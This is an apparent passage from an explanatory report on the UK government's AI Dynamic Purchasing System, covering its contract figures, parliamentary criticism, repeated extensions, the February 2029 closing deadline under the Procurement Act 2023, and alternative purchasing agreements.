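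The two G-Cloud editions in the table account for £186 million, more than four times the AI DPS total. CCS set up the AI DPS partly because G-Cloud covered only off-the-shelf software hosted in the cloud, but a lot of AI now comes in that form. A framework can also allow a direct award, while the AI DPS always requires a competition. A buyer who wants an ordinary subscription to an AI product may therefore see little reason to use the AI DPS, which is slower.

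### How reliable are the figures?

Problems with recording the purchasing route extend beyond the two IBM contracts. The notices for the NHS platform and the chest X-ray software give the procedure as "award of a contract without prior publication" and mention RM6200 only in the free text. BidsFactory lists the Health Research Authority's contract as a framework agreement in education and training, but both the contract type and the sector are wrong. Automated counts of call-offs will miss some because of entries like these.

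Another difficulty with the tracker is deciding what counts as AI. Tussell searches contract titles and descriptions for AI-related keywords, including product and company names. This can miss AI projects. DWP's order with Bayes Impact, for example, was titled "Universal Credit: Job Matching Test & Learn Phase", which contains no obvious keyword. The search can also include contracts that are mostly about something else. The tracker's largest suppliers include Hochtief, a construction group, with £300 million. Piggott calls the definition "prudently narrow" but concedes that deciding what is AI is "highly subjective".

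Award values may also be much higher than spending, because a notice usually gives the most a contract could be worth. Contracts Finder lists the Lunit contract at £116,023 to £223,543, and Tussell could reasonably record either figure. The range for Nexus AI is £9 million to £27 million. Spending through the AI DPS could therefore be well below £42 million even if Tussell had found every contract.

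Tussell also sells its data to companies that want government work, and it uses the tracker to urge them to get onto the right frameworks and book a product demonstration. This gives it a commercial reason to present the AI market as large and growing, so the £5.2 billion figure deserves some caution. It is harder to see what Tussell would gain from making the AI DPS look small.

A published total for spending through the AI DPS is hard to find. The Government Commercial Agency gives neither a spending figure nor a number of suppliers on its page for the system. It should know the total spending, because it charges suppliers a levy on what they invoice and has a standard template for them to report those invoices.

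In March 2026 an MP asked for the value of all AI contracts that government departments had awarded since July 2024. Ian Murray, a minister in the science department, gave no figure and referred the MP to Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, the two public sites that publish contract notices (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

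## What have critics said, and what will replace it?

Parliament's main criticisms of how the government buys AI are about the whole market, not the AI DPS in particular. A more immediate problem for the system is that it must close by 23 February 2029. In April 2022, Crown Commercial Service (CCS) was already asking for time to design a replacement. Its successor, the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), still does not name one on its page for the system.

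### What MPs found

The fullest criticism is in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine how the government spends public money. Technology suppliers, charities and academics told the Committee that a few large companies dominated the AI market, which could stifle competition and innovation. They also said that government procurement did not suit such a fast-changing market. A public body that builds its work around one product may find switching too costly, a problem called vendor lock-in, and so miss a better product that appears a year later.

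The evidence for this was fairly thin. The Committee cited five written submissions on the dominance of large suppliers and two on unsuitable procurement, and some came from companies that would like more government work. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had similarly found in its own review that January that procurement had not adapted to subscriptions or to a supply chain with fewer, larger companies, and that the public sector was not fully using its buying power.

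Officials told the Committee that they wanted to guide procurement centrally without making it harder to buy locally from small firms. They cited a deal with Microsoft for discounts across the public sector as an example of using the government's buying power. The deal may well save money, but it also gives buyers another reason to choose one of the largest suppliers.

A year later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), other MPs described the public sector as dependent on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and the government as "worryingly comfortable" with this. In October the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in, based on stronger in-house capacity and open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

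The campaign group Good Law Project has a different complaint, that public bodies are signing AI deals without any competition. Its *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports more than 280 such deals since Labour came to power in 2024, using figures from Sell to State, a company that tracks public contracts.

### How much of this applies to the AI DPS?

The Public Accounts Committee did not mention the AI DPS in its findings, and the system avoids some of the faults the committee described. New suppliers can join at any time, and most of those on the list are small. The AI DPS does less to prevent lock-in. The list of suppliers is up to date when a buyer runs a competition, but the buyer can then sign a contract for up to four years. That is a long time in AI, so buyers should often choose a shorter contract.

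Buyers cannot make direct awards through the AI DPS, so Good Law Project's complaint is mostly about other procurement routes. A count like this could still include some AI DPS contracts if buyers recorded the procedure wrongly, as the health department did for its imaging platform and chest X-ray software before Labour came to power.

The more specific objections to the AI DPS are that its entry checks reveal little about a supplier's AI and that buyers have used it much less than CCS expected. The Public Accounts Committee recommended that DSIT explain how a planned "AI sourcing and procurement framework" would give small suppliers a chance, get value from the government's spending power and provide buyers with the right skills. This recommendation did not address either objection.

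### What happened to the promised framework?

DSIT had announced the framework in its January 2025 blueprint for digital government. The framework was to include rapid procurement and, where appropriate, national tenders. In June 2025, the government accepted the Committee's recommendation and set a target of January 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). A new Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, drawing on DSIT, the Cabinet Office, CCS and other departments, would define the government's digital procurement strategy, with a particular focus on AI.

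The word "framework" is confusing here because the government's reply described something closer to a policy document than a framework agreement. It would "transparently outline how the government will engage a diverse range of suppliers". The government also promised to work with CCS to improve existing agreements for buying AI. The framework was therefore probably never meant to replace the AI DPS, although "national tenders" could have led to new agreements.

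Some observers doubted that the plan would work. TechMarketView (2025), a technology analyst firm, saw it as the latest of many attempts to find the right organisation for AI in government. It pointed out that ministers wanted more digital staff while also cutting administration costs by 16% and spending on consultants by £700 million a year.

DSIT missed the January target. On 18 May 2026 its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee with a new date of September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter. The reasons for the delay included a "reset" of the Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence and the restructuring that created GCA. Mian told the Committee that DSIT would still deliver the recommendations "in full", so the framework was still planned at that point.

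The progress Mian reported was mostly on existing routes. DSIT had worked with GCA to improve them, "particularly the AI Dynamic Purchasing System", and the government was using a Commercial Innovation Hub to test what the new procurement law allowed. DSIT was thus counting work on the AI DPS towards a recommendation about a separate framework, and in practice the two had begun to merge. Mian gave the number of suppliers on the AI DPS and the share that were small, but these figures are weak evidence of improvement because joining is so easy.

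On the same day, the Cabinet Office and DSIT sent the Committee another letter, about digital suppliers in general. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), they marked six recommendations as closed and reported on setting up the Centre, whose reset had helped to delay the framework. The Committee replied on 4 June that the departments had not fully implemented several of the recommendations and asked for details of their digital commercial capability, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) records.

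Then the government disbanded DSIT. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the decision had put the new administration under pressure to explain its AI and science strategy. By September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was working across the Cabinet Office and a new business department, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). It is unclear which department took over the promise, or whether anyone published the framework by the September deadline.

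The government has also started the Sovereign AI Research and Development Procurement Scheme, worth £100 million over its lifetime. Its first four competitions cover NHS productivity, more efficient computing, AI for defence and security testing for AI agents (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*). The scheme aims to help promising British start-ups grow (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*). It does not replace the AI DPS either, because it pays for work on problems that the government has chosen and is of little use to a council that wants an ordinary chatbot.

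### Five extensions

CCS extended the AI DPS five times after its first 18 months.

| Notice | Time added | New end date | Estimated total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 (launch) | 18 months | Early March 2022 | £200 million |
| April 2022 | 12 months | 2 March 2023 | £200 million |
| Reported in the November 2023 notice | 8 months | Early November 2023 | Not stated |
| November 2023 | 12 months | 4 November 2024 | £200 million |
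| July 2024 | 24 months | 4 November 2026 | £200 million |
| November 2025 | Almost 28 months | 23 February 2029 | £400 million |

The original plan allowed for at most 42 months, including both optional extensions. The extension in Crown Commercial Service's *Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2023) brought the total to 50 months. If the system stays open until February 2029, it will have run for almost eight and a half years. Running past the plan was not improper, because a DPS has no fixed maximum length.

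In all four extension notices, CCS said it wanted "an appropriate amount of time to design the replacement agreement". By the closing date, almost seven years will have passed since it first gave that reason, and it did not explain in any of the notices why the design was taking so long. The new procurement law may be part of the reason, since CCS would have had little incentive to build a replacement under rules that the government was about to abolish.

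In the November 2025 notice, Crown Commercial Service doubled the estimated value to £400 million, also without explanation. It called the figure "only an estimate" and may have wanted room for a few very large contracts.

Some of the official notices are late or inconsistent. CCS published the April 2022 extension notice about eight weeks after the first 18 months had ended, although it may have agreed the extension earlier. In the last three notices, it classified the system as a framework agreement rather than a dynamic purchasing system. The end-date field in the November 2025 notice still shows 23 February 2026, but the text below it gives 23 February 2029. The later date is correct, and the Government Commercial Agency gives that date to buyers.

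### Why there cannot be a sixth extension

Under the transitional rules for the Procurement Act 2023, a DPS set up under the old law must end on its own closing date or on 23 February 2029, whichever comes first. Public bodies could extend an older DPS only during the first twelve months after the Act took effect, according to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance*.

This explains why CCS extended the AI DPS in November 2025, when the agreement still had almost a year to run. CCS had only three months left to extend it, and chose the longest extension available. The deadline for doing so was 23 February 2026, the same date as in the notice's end-date field, so somebody at CCS may have confused the extension deadline with the end date.

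*The Procurement Act 2023 (Commencement No. 3 and Transitional and Saving Provisions)* (2024), the regulations that brought in the new regime, originally set 27 October 2025 as the last day for changes and 27 October 2028 as the final closing date. Readers may still come across these dates, but the government later postponed the start of the new regime by four months, which moved both deadlines back by the same amount. Capital Law's *Frameworks and dynamic markets under the Procurement Act 2023* explains that older framework agreements have no common deadline and continue until they expire.

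### What a dynamic market would change

GCA must set up its new agreements under the 2023 Act, as it explains in *Procurement Act 2023*. The Act replaced DPSs with "dynamic markets". Suppliers would notice little difference when joining one, because a dynamic market must also stay open to any company that meets its conditions.

The Act drops the rule that confined DPSs to "commonly used purchases", so a replacement from GCA could include AI that a supplier builds from scratch without questions about whether it is eligible.

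Under a dynamic market, buyers would also have to publish a tender notice for each contract, whereas under the AI DPS they can simply invite the suppliers on their exported list. A company that was not yet a member could apply to join and bid at the same time, and in most cases the buyer would have to consider its application before ruling it out. Public notices should also make contracts easier to trace, if buyers fill them in correctly.

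The biggest gain for AI may be the "competitive flexible procedure", which lets a buyer design the stages of its own competition. In 2025 the housing ministry and DSIT used it to look for an AI tool that would speed up planning decisions. They planned to give shortlisted companies two weeks to build prototypes, then choose a winner after seeing the prototypes work. A buyer would learn far more from this than from written answers. But companies generally build the prototypes at their own expense, which is harder for a small firm.

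A dynamic market would not automatically have stricter entry checks. The Act allows conditions on technical ability if they are proportionate, so GCA could ask for evidence of past AI work, but it could also keep the present tests.

GCA could choose a framework agreement instead. The Act allows an "open framework", which reopens to new suppliers at intervals. Buyers could then make direct awards in some cases, but a start-up that missed one opening might wait years for the next.

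### Choosing between GCA's agreements

Buyers already have other ways to buy AI. CCS counted four partial routes in 2020, and the Government Commercial Agency (GCA)'s *Artificial intelligence solutions* now lists nine agreements, including the AI DPS. The matches below are rough starting points based on GCA's short descriptions.

| What the buyer wants | Agreement to try first |
|---|---|
| AI that a supplier adapts or builds for it | AI DPS |
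| A ready-made product in the cloud, or access to a language model | G-Cloud 14 |
| Automation of routine processes | Automation Marketplace |
| Data analysis software | Big Data and Analytics |
| Computing power for its own models | Cloud Compute 2 |
| AI features in finance or personnel software | Back Office Software 2 |
| A very new kind of technology | SPARK |
| AI as part of a larger IT project | Technology Services 3 |
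| Software bought along with hardware | Technology Products & Associated Services 2 |

A single purchase can fit several rows. The council that wanted a chatbot could buy a standard one through G-Cloud, possibly by direct award, without inviting bids. If it wanted the supplier to adapt the product and needed clear terms on who would own the result, the AI DPS would suit it better, and the competition would let it compare prices. If the chatbot was a small part of a new website, Technology Services 3 might make more sense. The council should decide what it needs before choosing an agreement, because the agreement determines which suppliers it can consider and whether they have to compete.

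The choice also affects the problem the Public Accounts Committee raised. The leading developers of language models have generally not sold through these agreements themselves, and public bodies have used their models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud services are on G-Cloud. A buyer that takes this route may get an excellent model quickly, but its money goes to one of the largest companies in the market.

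GCA will have to reconsider at least part of this overlap by 2029. SPARK and the Automation Marketplace are also DPSs that predate the new Act, so the same deadline applies to them, and GCA could merge all three into one dynamic market.
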